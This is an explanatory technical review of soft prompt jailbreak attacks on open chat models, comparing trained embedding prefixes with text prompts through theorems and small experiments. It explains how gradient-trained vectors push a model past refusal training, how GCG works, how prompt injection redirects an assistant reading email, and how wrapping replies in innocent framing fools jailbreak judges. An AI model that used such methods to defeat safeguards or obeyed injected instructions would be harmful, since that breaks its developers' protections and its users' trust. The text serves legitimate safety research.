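# Soft prompt attacks on frozen language models: how trained prefixes compare with text prompts

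## What a soft prompt is and how it becomes an attack

A language model first converts each piece of its input text, called a token, into a list of numbers, called a vector. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can skip the text and supply vectors directly. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that a training procedure adjusts until the model behaves in a chosen way. The model is called frozen because its own weights stay fixed during this training. A hard prompt is made of tokens from the model's vocabulary, whether or not a person could read it.

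A soft prompt can make a chat model comply with requests that it normally refuses. Text can sometimes do the same, but usually with much more work. One possible reason is expressivity, the range of behaviours that some input of a given kind can produce in a given model. The vocabulary offers only a limited set of vectors, so perhaps no text would have the effect. The other possible reason is search difficulty, meaning that such text exists but is too hard to find. Most experiments on soft prompts reflect both factors at once, so their results are hard to interpret.

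Soft prompts began as an efficient way to adapt a model to a task. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained a small block of vectors that made a frozen model turn tables of data into sentences. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, simplified the method by training vectors only at the model's input. Separately, researchers tried to attack chat models with automated searches for text that would defeat safety training. These mostly failed until Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to propose token swaps and keeps the best. Later in 2023, Leo Schwinn and three co-authors briefly discussed attacking through vectors instead of text, and Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt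 Threats*, carried out such attacks on several open chat models.

### From text to next-token probabilities

Suppose someone asks Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model that Meta released in 2023, why a bicycle stays upright. The software wraps the question in a chat template, which adds a system message and markers for whose turn it is. A tokenizer then cuts the resulting string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000. Each token corresponds to one row of a table called the embedding matrix. That row, a list of 4,096 real numbers in this model, is the token's embedding.

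From this point, the model uses only the embeddings, not the text. They pass through 32 layers, and each layer updates the numbers at every position using that position and the ones before it. The model then multiplies the final layer's output at the last position by another fixed matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process for the next one.

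A soft prompt enters the model between the embedding table and the first layer. In the notation of Lester and colleagues, *n* tokens become a matrix with *n* rows, a soft prompt is a matrix with *p* rows of the same width, and the model receives the two stacked together. The layers process all *p* + *n* rows in the same way. Lester and colleagues put the trained rows before the text, while Schwinn and colleagues put theirs directly after the request. The number of trained vectors is called the prefix length in both cases, although the second placement is not literally a prefix.

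A soft prompt of ten vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat has 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 trained numbers, compared with the model's roughly 7 billion frozen weights. The proportion in the original work was even smaller, with five vectors, or 20,480 numbers, steering a model with 11 billion weights. A hard prompt of ten tokens also reaches the first layer as 40,960 numbers, but its writer makes only ten choices, each among 32,000 fixed rows of the embedding table. That allows about 10<sup>45</sup> different prompts, but they are isolated points in a continuous space, and the points between them can't be written as text.

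### Training the vectors

The attacker picks a target reply and adjusts the vectors to make that reply probable. With *x* for the request, *P* for the soft prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₘ for the tokens of the target, the quantity to minimise is

L(P) = −[ log p(y₁ | x, P) + log p(y₂ | x, P, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, P, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) ]

This is the cross-entropy of the target. In an invented example, the target has three tokens, to which the model at first gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.61 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 5.52. If training raises these probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, the loss drops to 0.21. Most of the drop comes from the first token, which had the lowest initial probability.

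To lower the loss, the attacker computes its gradient, which gives for each number the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that number moved slightly. Ordinary training applies gradients to the weights. Here they pass back through the frozen layers and change only *P*. Schwinn and colleagues used the update

P ← P − α · sign(∇L(P))

in which every one of the trained numbers moves by the same small step α, up or down, whichever lowers the loss. They tried several other optimisers and found this one the most stable. All the vectors move at once, and nothing limits how far they may travel from the embeddings of real tokens. An individual attack trains one soft prompt for one request. A universal attack trains a single soft prompt on the average loss over many requests, in the hope that it will also work on new ones.

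*Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, describes soft prompting as turning the discrete search for the best hard prompt into a continuous one. In exchange, the attacker loses the ability to read the prompt as text. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary tokens nearest to their trained vectors and found tight clusters of related words around a single vector, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequences as a whole made little sense. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) trained the embeddings of the request's own tokens instead of adding vectors. These embeddings moved so little that rounding each one to its nearest token gave back the original request exactly. The closest text to a working attack can therefore be the same request that the model was trained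 to refuse.

### Why the target is usually an agreeable opening

Zou and colleagues searched for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply with an opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. They left the rest of the reply open. They give two reasons for not targeting a complete harmful answer. Many different answers would satisfy the request, and the one the attacker wrote out may be unlikely for this particular model. A full answer also fits only one request, so it doesn't help in a universal attack. The target includes the restatement because, if it were the word "Sure" alone, the search could succeed by finding a prompt that changes the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. With a short opening as the target, the attacker also doesn't need to know the answer.

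So little is enough because of how developers teach models to refuse. They start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it to imitate replies written by people. Then they train it on preferences between replies, so that declining a harmful request earns a better score than answering it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that this training mostly changes the first few tokens of the reply. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of the same model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when the researchers forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they supplied the safety-trained models with the first tokens of a harmful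 answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part grew longer.

Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training data. Example replies written by people do not start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway. In preference training, a model that opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation, so it almost never receives a penalty for one. *Safety Alignment* dates from 2024 and tested small models, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) still describes most safety training methods as relying too heavily on the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues also found that training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals often made a model harder to attack.

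The agreeable opening is a proxy for what the attacker wants, and the model can produce one without the other. During training the model is given the target's earlier tokens, but in use it has to produce them itself, so a low loss does not guarantee the opening. Even when the opening appears, the rest of the reply may not be what the attacker wants. Li and colleagues show replies that begin exactly as intended and continue with only a list of chapter headings. They therefore treat the target as a training aid, and count an attack as successful if the reply contains the harmful information, whatever its first words.

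### Vectors at the input and vectors at every layer

Some authors use the terms "soft prompt" and "prefix-tuning" loosely, but Li and Liang's prefix-tuning sets vectors at every layer of the model, not just the first. With a soft prompt, the attacker chooses the vectors that enter the first layer at the extra positions, and the frozen model computes everything above that. In prefix-tuning, trained vectors replace the model's own at those positions in every layer. Each layer of a transformer keeps two vectors per position, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later positions. For ten positions in Llama-2-7B-Chat, prefix-tuning would therefore train 10 × 32 × 2 × 4,096 numbers, about 2.6 million, or 64 times as many as a soft prompt of the same length.

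Li and Liang rank the methods by expressivity, with hard prompts lowest, soft prompts above them and prefix-tuning at the top. A hard prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors are rows of the embedding matrix, and prefix-tuning can reproduce the keys and values that a soft prompt placed at the front produces. In their test, GPT-2 wrote restaurant descriptions from tables. Prefix-tuning scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with descriptions written by people. Training only input vectors scored 62.2 with ten vectors and 48.1 with one.

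The drop may mean, as they concluded, that input vectors are not expressive enough, but it could also reflect poor training. Twenty input vectors scored 61.9, no better than ten, and the extra vectors are unlikely to have reduced what the prompt could do. Lester and colleagues later matched full retraining with input vectors alone on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, once the model had 11 billion weights. So even when gradients guide the search, a poor score from a soft prompt does not prove that soft prompts can't do better.

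### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and access

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker is normally the user. In prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider who places text in the data a model reads and so makes it follow the outsider's instruction instead of the user's. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize today's email, and one message might tell the assistant to forward the others to a stranger. Forwarding email is an ordinary task, so refusal training doesn't prevent this. The model fails by treating data as instructions. A success rate for one kind of attack is little guide to the other, so it helps to check which one a paper measured. Schwinn and colleagues, for example, call GCG a prompt injection attack, although the paper that introduced GCG used it for jailbreaks.

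The attacks also differ in the access they demand, both while the attacker prepares them and at the moment of use.

| Method | To prepare it | To use it |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreak | Send text and read replies | Send text |
| GCG | Weights and gradients of the target model, or of a similar one | Send text |
| Soft prompt | Weights and gradients | Feed vectors in place of token embeddings |
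| Prefix-tuning | Weights and gradients | Write keys and values at every layer |
| Fine-tuning | Weights and gradients | Run the altered model |

A soft prompt attack requires white-box access, which means having the model's weights and gradients and being able to feed in vectors directly. This rules out models offered only through a text interface and settings where the attacker controls only a web page or an email, leaving models that people can download. Someone who has the weights could retrain them instead, so soft prompts add little to what a determined attacker can already do, apart from saving time and memory. They are useful for research because they leave the weights unchanged. Whatever the reply contains must therefore come from the original model or the trained vectors, and training on a short, uninformative target limits how much comes from the vectors.

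### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that pass a stated test for success. The oldest test is keyword matching, in which a program searches the reply for refusal phrases such as "Sorry" or "I can't assist" and records a success if it finds none. The usual alternative is a judge model (a second language model or a trained classifier) that classifies the reply as harmful or not.

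The scoring method can affect the reported success rate more than the attack does. When Li and colleagues ran the soft prompt method of Schwinn and colleagues on 520 requests to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, keyword matching gave a success rate of 82.69%. Two judge models, which both had to rate a reply as harmful, gave 18.08%. Most of the replies contained neither a stock refusal phrase nor anything harmful. Keyword matching can also undercount successes, because a harmful answer may include a legal warning that is on the keyword list. Li and colleagues' own method, tested on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored 38.65% by keywords and 72.69% by judges. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap of the three, though not for soft prompts. Attacks written in less common languages scored 96.0% by keywords and 2.7% by a judge.

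Judges are better, but their verdicts can still be wrong. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, wrapped harmful replies in innocent-looking framing without altering the harmful text. This changed the verdicts of general chat models acting as judges between 57% and 100% of the time. Adding just one sentence of refusal at the front changed the verdict in 39% to 88% of cases. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) concludes that no judging strategy clearly comes closest to human judgment.

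Experimenters also have to choose which reply to judge. Training a soft prompt takes many steps, each step changes the vectors slightly, and an experimenter can generate a reply from the vectors at any step. Success at the final step counts a request as broken only if the final vectors produce a harmful reply, while success at any step counts it as broken if at least one reply generated along the way was harmful. Here is an invented run with four requests, an individual soft prompt for each, and five checks during 200 steps of training.

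| Request | Step 40 | Step 80 | Step 120 | Step 160 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| B | safe | harmful | safe | safe | safe |
| C | safe | safe | harmful | harmful | safe |
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Only A succeeds at the final step, a success rate of 25%. A, B and C each succeed at one or more steps, which raises the rate to 75%. No single stopping point would have given more than 50%, so the 75% figure describes an attacker who reads every reply and keeps the good ones. That is realistic enough for someone working at home on a downloaded model, but it would be misleading for one finished soft prompt that has to work the first time.

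Schwinn and colleagues mostly count an attack as successful if it works at any of 20 checks spaced evenly through training. An earlier version of their paper also measured success at the first step where the agreeable opening appeared. On Llama-2, the success rate was 68.5% by that measure, compared with 100% for success at any step. For universal attacks, they noticed that the final vectors did worse than earlier ones, which suggests that training can continue too long.

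Counting a success at any step also makes it more likely that chance or a judging error will produce one. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies, independently each time, then over 20 checks it would record a success for 64% of requests that received only safe replies. Harmful replies can also occur by chance. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests 100 times each, with no attack, their judge counted half of the requests as broken. A success rate over 20 steps should therefore be compared with the rate for 20 replies to the plain request, scored by the same judge.

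## What has been proved about soft and hard prompts

Most theorems about prompts concern expressivity, which is whether any prompt exists that produces a given output. The main exception, from 2026, shows how hard it can be to find a good text prompt. Several of the strongest theorems apply to a transformer whose weights the researchers wrote by hand, and such a transformer may have little in common with a trained one.

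### How many outputs one vector can select

If a model always picks the most probable next token, the same input always produces the same output. An input consisting of a single token from a vocabulary of size *V* can therefore produce at most *V* different continuations, however long they run, and an input of *k* tokens at most *V*<sup>k</sup>. A trained vector can take infinitely many values, so this limit doesn't apply to it, but that alone doesn't show that a transformer can turn those values into different outputs.

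In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) showed how to construct a transformer, for any vocabulary size *V* and output length *N*, that can produce any of the *V*<sup>N</sup> possible sequences when given the right trained vector. The transformer has one attention layer with two heads, followed by a three-layer network. The vector has *N* numbers, and the *i*-th is (Yᵢ − 1)/*V*, where Yᵢ is the vocabulary position of the *i*-th token in the desired output.

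For a vocabulary of ten tokens and the desired output 4, 1, 8, the vector is (0.3, 0, 0.7). To produce the first token, one attention head copies the vector and the other adds 1 at the current position, which gives (1.3, 0, 0.7). The next layers subtract 1 from every number, replace negative results with zero and add up what remains, leaving 0.3. The final layer scores each of the ten tokens with its own straight line. At 0.3, token 4 has the highest score, 0.04, compared with 0.03 for tokens 3 and 5. At the next position, the same steps pick out the second number.

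Their other theorem covers replies that depend on the user's input. In the simplest case, the user enters one token and the model replies with one. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*<sup>V</sup> ways to assign a reply to every possible input. For a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27, and a one-token text prompt can select at most three of them. In a second constructed transformer, one trained vector can select any of the 27 because its numbers list the reply to each input. Petrov and colleagues extend the result to longer replies by adding trained vectors, and to longer inputs by adding layers.

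In both constructions, the vector contains the answer and the transformer only looks it up. Petrov and colleagues point out that trained transformers don't work like this, so they also tested LLaMA-7B, a trained model with a 32,000-token vocabulary. They fed it each token in turn and got 24,426 distinct completions. When they varied a single vector instead, a non-exhaustive search found 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences. One trained vector can therefore produce more distinct outputs than one token can in a real model. However, two tokens of text allow about a billion different prompts. The comparison holds the length fixed, so it doesn't show whether slightly longer text would produce the same 46,812 sequences.

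Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved a related result for functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another and change only gradually with their input. They rounded inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite list of possible functions, and then built a transformer that holds the whole list and uses the soft prompt to select one. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, given the right prefix. It adds that the proof doesn't mean anyone could learn that prefix in practice.

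Other theorems cover transformers that nobody designed for the purpose. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that, for almost every setting of the weights, the kind of layer used in GPT-style models can produce any output vector, given the right input vector. Such a layer normalises its input, processes it and adds the result back to the original. Training is extremely unlikely to reach one of the exceptions, so safety training can't rule out harmful output in principle. But the theorem only shows that an input exists, and that input need not correspond to any text. The theorem also lets the whole input vary, whereas adding a soft prompt to a request leaves the request itself unchanged.

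Jiang and Haghtalab assume exact real numbers, and computers round. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, calculated the effect of rounding. If *m* vectors of *d* numbers each can reach size *r*, and the model can't register differences smaller than ε, then a soft prompt of *m* vectors can produce at most

(1 + 2r/ε)<sup>dm</sup>

different outputs. For a rough idea of scale, suppose 2r/ε is 1,000 in a model with *d* = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. One vector could then produce every sequence of a given length only up to about 2,700 tokens. In experiments, Meyer and colleagues found that their bound was too generous by a factor of less than ten. Even a tenth of 2,700 is far more than the few words of an agreeable opening, so rounding is unlikely to be what stops a soft prompt attack.

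### What text prompts can't do, and how hard they are to find

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied text prompts directly in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. They define a task as a finite list of queries, each with one correct answer, and put the same prompt before every query. The prompt succeeds if the average cross-entropy of the correct answers falls below a chosen threshold. The prompt's length may grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the answers.

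Deciding whether a successful prompt exists is NP-complete, which means that anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that is quick in every case. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three parts each. Yu and colleagues convert any such list into a transformer and a task, so that a successful prompt exists exactly when some choice satisfies all the conditions. The result still holds for a task with only one query, as in an individual attack.

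NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast method works for every transformer and every task, but some specially built transformers are enough to make that true. A particular chat model may still be easy to search, and GCG does find working text for some of them. The theorem also doesn't compare text with vectors, because Yu and colleagues did not analyse the search for soft prompts. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best soft prompt. Researchers have observed in experiments that soft prompts are easier to find, but they haven't proved it.

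An expressivity theorem in the same paper shows that text prompts are incomplete, meaning that for some sets of queries, no transformer can give every possible set of answers when only the text prompt changes. The proof uses two queries whose outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, so no prompt can make the transformer answer them very differently. The theorem requires answers of unlimited length. For answers up to a fixed length, Yu and colleagues prove that a suitably designed transformer can give every possible set. A jailbreak usually aims to elicit only an opening of a few words, so the incompleteness theorem has little bearing on it.

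A short prompt hardly changes the average loss per token on a much longer answer, because its influence fades as the answer goes on. It can still strongly affect the start of the answer. The start matters most for a jailbreak, since safety training mostly changes the opening tokens, as Qi and colleagues found. A short text prompt could therefore get a model past the point where it would refuse before the prompt's influence fades.

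When a prompt is long enough compared with the query and the answer, the model gives an answer nearly the same probability for all queries of the same length that end in the same token. For *N* such queries with *N* different answers, the average loss can't fall much below ln *N*. With ten queries that is 2.30, the loss of a model that gives each of the ten answers a probability of one in ten regardless of the query. This would limit a universal attack, whose replies have to differ from one request to the next, but not an individual attack, which needs only one reply. Prompts whose length stays in proportion to the answer can avoid this problem, although Yu and colleagues prove this only for some transformers.

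They also ran a small test on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a strict step-by-step proof. The medium prompt was an outline of the solution, about a tenth as long as the full answer. The long prompt contained the outlines for all 90 problems. The table gives the number of problems solved at the first attempt.

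| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Medium | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Long | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The medium prompt contains much of the solution, so its advantage over the short one isn't evidence about length. Comparing the medium and long prompts is fairer because both contain the right outline. With the extra 89 outlines in the long prompt, each model solved 7 to 16 fewer problems, and some of the wrong answers followed an outline meant for a different problem. The models still did much better with the long prompt than with none, so they were still using the question to at least some extent.

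Yu and colleagues prove that the success rate of a universal text prompt carries over to new queries of the same kind if the training queries greatly outnumber the tokens in the prompt. For a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the theorem requires about 176,000 training queries to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rates on training and new queries differ by at most ten percentage points. Attackers may need far fewer in practice. The proof relies on the number of possible prompts being finite, so it doesn't apply directly to soft prompts.

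Yu and colleagues present their limits as a fundamental difference between hard and soft prompts. They also note that the positive theorems about soft prompts use different settings, several of them with specially constructed transformers, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The fading and the drowning both arise because prompt and query share a fixed total of attention, which is also true of soft prompts. The problem can therefore appear with vectors from the vocabulary, and using vectors outside it may not remove the problem.

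### How a prefix changes one attention layer

In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can see. The layer computes a score *s*ⱼ for each content token *j*, meaning each token of the request or the reply, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The output is t = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, where vⱼ is the value vector of token *j*. One prefix vector adds one more score, s₀, and one more value, w. The new score appears in the denominator of every weight but leaves the other scores as they were. If α is the weight that now goes to the prefix, every content weight shrinks by the same factor:

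a′ⱼ = (1 − α) aⱼ

t′ = (1 − α) t + α w

The new output is a mix of the old output and a fixed vector *w*. The content affects how much of *w* enters the mix, but not the direction of *w*. Fine-tuning the weights, by contrast, can change the attention scores.

Suppose there are two content tokens, A followed by B. At the position of B, the exponentials of the scores are 1 for A and 3 for B, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. If A has the value (0, 4) and B has the value (4, 0), the output is (3, 1). Adding a prefix vector whose score has the exponential 4 and whose value is (2, 6) changes the weights to 0.125 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.5 for the prefix. B still gets three times as much attention as A, but the output is now (2.5, 3.5), halfway between (3, 1) and the prefix's value (2, 6).

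This makes some very small tasks impossible. Suppose a second request also ends in B but has a different first token, and its output is (1, 3). The task is to swap the two outputs, so that the first request gives (1, 3) and the second gives (3, 1). Each new output must lie on the line segment between the old output and *w*. For the first request, *w* would therefore have to lie on the line from (3, 1) through (1, 3), either at (1, 3) or beyond it. For the second, *w* would have to lie on the same line at (3, 1) or beyond it in the opposite direction. No vector satisfies both conditions. Adding more prefix vectors doesn't help, because both requests end in the same token and so give the same relative attention to the prefix positions, which means the whole prefix contributes the same single average vector to both.

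Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a single transformer layer that meets mild conditions, they constructed two training examples with the same last token that no soft prompt of any length can jointly fit. In their experiments on three such datasets, adding prompt vectors stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while retraining part of the layer brought the error almost to zero. Even when the examples don't share a last token, fitting *n* of them can still require at least *n* prompt vectors.

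Their theorem for deeper models is more conditional. Each layer has an attention block followed by a small network, and each of these two parts adds its result to its input. Suppose that, in every part, changing the input always changes the result by a smaller amount. The result then can't cancel the difference between two inputs, so no prompt can make two different inputs lead to the same output. This condition can fail once the prompt vectors grow large. When Wang, Chauhan and colleagues trained a soft prompt on LLaMA-7B, the overall size of its vectors kept growing until the loss stopped falling. Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on the size of their attack vectors, so this theorem gives little reason to expect their attacks to fail.

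### Whether the limit holds in deep models

Petrov and colleagues tested the limit on a transformer with one layer and one attention head. They trained it to sort ten digits into ascending order, and it got 91% of sequences exactly right. After full fine-tuning, it could sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a prefix of one vector instead gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

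When the original training had covered several tasks, prefixes did much better. Petrov and colleagues trained a model to sort digits in ascending order, sort them in descending order, add one to each or add two to each, with nothing in the input to show which task it should do. Without a prefix, it did each task about a quarter of the time. With a prefix trained for one task, it did that task between 90% and 98% of the time. A larger model with a prefix of ten vectors could also sort the digits and add one to each with 93% accuracy, although its original training had not included that combination. But accuracy was only 1% on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred. A prefix of 12 vectors scored 0% on this counting task, while LoRA, a method that trains a small correction to the weights, scored 92% with the same number of trained parameters. The prefix therefore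 didn't fail because it had too few parameters.

These are toy models, and the rule about relative attention covers only one layer at a time, because the next layer receives outputs that the prefix has already changed. In the example with A and B, A can attend only to itself when there is no prefix, so its output is (0, 4), while the output at B is (3, 1). Suppose the next layer scores a pair of positions by multiplying their vectors number by number and adding the results. At B, the score is then 4 for A and 10 for B itself. If half of A's attention also goes to the prefix, A's output becomes (1, 5), and the output at B is (2.5, 3.5) as before. The scores at B are now 20 for A and 18.5 for B itself, so the prefix has reversed the order and B attends more to A than to itself in the second layer.

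Petrov and colleagues worked out this effect themselves and argue that it is limited. In the next layer, the prefix can add one term to the attention score that depends on the position doing the attending and another that depends on the position receiving attention. Unlike fine-tuning, it can't add a new term that depends on both together. This probably explains the failure on the counting task, because counting how often a digit occurs requires comparing pairs of positions to find those with the same digit. However, the calculation leaves out the networks between attention layers, and they don't prove that the limit holds in a full-sized model.

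Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute the explanation for large models. They trained a prefix for Llama-2-7B-Chat and examined attention in the model's last layer. After removing the share that went to the prefix and rescaling the rest, they found that the pattern over the real tokens had changed considerably. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they compared the vectors at layer 18 with those of the original model. Prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 vectors gave similarity scores of 0.88, 0.82 and 0.80, where 1 means no change.

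The attention maps contradict any claim that a prefix leaves attention unchanged throughout a deep model, but not the calculation for a single layer. They come from only two example inputs. The similarity figures are weaker evidence because they compare a layer's output vectors, not its attention weights, and a prefix also changes those vectors by adding its own values in amounts that depend on the input.

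A large change isn't necessarily useful. LoRA left the similarity at 0.998, yet on an emotion classification test the same Qwen model scored 26.8% with LoRA and 21.2% with a prefix. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute prefixes' poor results to α in the equation above. A prefix that is long compared with the input takes up much of the attention, leaving less for the input. When the input is long, α is small and the prefix has little effect. This is close to what Yu and colleagues proved about text.

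A longer prefix should also be more flexible, since each vector can contribute a new direction to the output, but Petrov and colleagues found that prefixes made little use of this. The relative attention across the prefix positions stayed almost the same whatever the input, so the contributions added up to nearly the same direction each time. The researchers suspect that each vector has to both attract attention and supply a useful value, and that these requirements conflict during training.

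It also matters whether the soft prompt comes before or after the request. When it comes before, the model computes the soft prompt's vectors in deeper layers from the soft prompt alone, so they are the same for every request. When it comes after, as in the attacks of Schwinn and colleagues, those vectors also depend on the request, so the rule that a prefix contributes a fixed vector no longer holds beyond the first layer. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether vectors placed after the request can do more than vectors placed before it.

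### What the theorems mean for attacks

A jailbreak looks more like choosing among the four tasks than like learning to count. A safety-trained model has learned to refuse, but it still has much of what it needs to comply, since the base version of Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to most of the instructions Qi and colleagues tried. The attack only has to switch the model from refusing to complying. Petrov and colleagues saw a similar switch in the four-task model, where the attention outputs gave no indication of the coming task until a prefix was added, and then formed a separate cluster for each task. They conclude that successful adversarial prompts reveal skills that safety training has hidden but not removed.

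That conclusion is reasonable for short prompts, but it isn't a theorem about all prompts. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) considers untrained transformers with random weights, which have no skills to reveal. For any function in a broad class of smooth functions, a soft prompt almost surely exists that makes such a transformer approximate it, and the approximation improves as the prompt gets longer. In these cases the prompt carries the information. A soft prompt that makes a trained model produce a random string must also carry information of its own.

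The theorems differ in how broadly they apply to trained models. The calculation for a single attention layer applies to any layer of the standard kind, whatever its weights. The limit due to rounding is almost as general, and the result of Jiang and Haghtalab covers nearly all weights for the layers they studied. The *V*<sup>N</sup> theorem and the universality proof of Wang, Chauhan and colleagues show only that a suitable transformer exists. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) criticises universality proofs for using weights that are designed to make prompt tuning work and don't reflect how pretrained models behave.

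None of these theorems shows whether text could do the same as a particular soft prompt in a particular chat model. A soft prompt can do more than text of the same length, but an attacker can usually write longer text. Someone could prove that such text exists by finding it, but ruling it out would take a proof about that model's weights, because a search that finds nothing may have missed it.

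## Small experiments that measure how much a prefix controls

A chat model has too many possible text prompts to try them all, but an exhaustive search is easy when the vocabulary is small enough. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) used networks that predict coin flips. The networks' vocabulary has two tokens, heads and tails, so there are only 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 hard prompts of length six. The researchers tried all 64, so if a soft prompt of the same length does better, it can't be because they missed a better hard prompt.

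### Adapting a network to one coin

The team trained two networks. One was a transformer with one attention layer, and the other was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. Each training sequence was 100 flips of one coin, whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. To predict the next flip well, a network had to estimate that chance from the flips so far. The team then froze the networks and looked for prefixes of length six that would adapt them to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

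The measure of success was regret, meaning how much more log loss the network builds up than a predictor that knows the coin. With a soft prompt, both networks reached the best possible performance over 50 flips, the length used for tuning, and got only slightly worse up to 200. None of the 64 hard prompts reached the best possible performance. A short calculation shows that an ideal predictor's expected regret over 50 flips is about 1.5 with no prefix and 0.6 with the best hard prompt (one head and five tails), compared with zero if it knew the coin.

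Genewein and colleagues also tried prefixes with two freely trained numbers at each position, in place of the two that encode heads or tails. These fell short too, so continuous values alone were not enough. The embedding layer maps the two numbers linearly to 128, which confines such a prefix to a plane within the 128-dimensional space. A soft prompt sets all 128 numbers directly and can leave that plane, which the researchers suggest explains its advantage. They also point out that language models usually have more tokens than embedding dimensions, the reverse of the coin experiment. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so its vocabulary is far less restrictive than a choice between heads and tails. The size of the gap in the coin experiment is therefore a poor guide to the gap in a chat model.

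### Prompts as evidence

Genewein and colleagues explain prompting as a form of Bayesian inference. A network trained to minimise log loss over many tasks comes to approximate a predictor that weighs up which task it is facing:

P(next token | context) = sum over tasks of P(next token | task) × P(task | context)

A prompt becomes part of the context and changes the second factor, the probability of each task. For coins of every bias, the formula gives a predicted chance of heads of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after *h* heads in *n* flips. A hard prompt has the same effect as six extra flips.

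One head and five tails give a prediction of 2/8, or 25%, while six tails give 12.5%. No choice of six flips gives 20%. The prediction is also easy to shift. If five of the next ten flips are heads, it rises from 25% to 39%. Even the best six tokens therefore can't match the soft prompt, but a longer text can come close. After a prefix of 50 flips with ten heads, the prediction would start at 21% and rise only to 26% over the same ten flips, and the ideal predictor's regret would drop to about 0.1. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that if the target is a single task that the training covered, some sufficiently long hard prompt makes an ideal predictor almost optimal.

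Six positions are enough for the soft prompt because it doesn't have to imitate coin flips. When the researchers plotted the networks' internal states, one main direction tracked the number of flips so far and another tracked the ratio of heads to tails. The soft prompt moved the transformer's state outside the region that real flips reach, and the transformer's later predictions were still stable.

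The best text prompt can also look unlike typical data from the task. In a companion study, *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) considered a predictor trained on two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with a 70% chance. Suppose the aim is to make it predict the 70% coin using six flips. A natural prompt would be four heads and two tails, which makes that coin 21 times as likely as the other. Six heads make it about 1,800 times as likely, although the 70% coin produces six heads in a row only 12% of the time.

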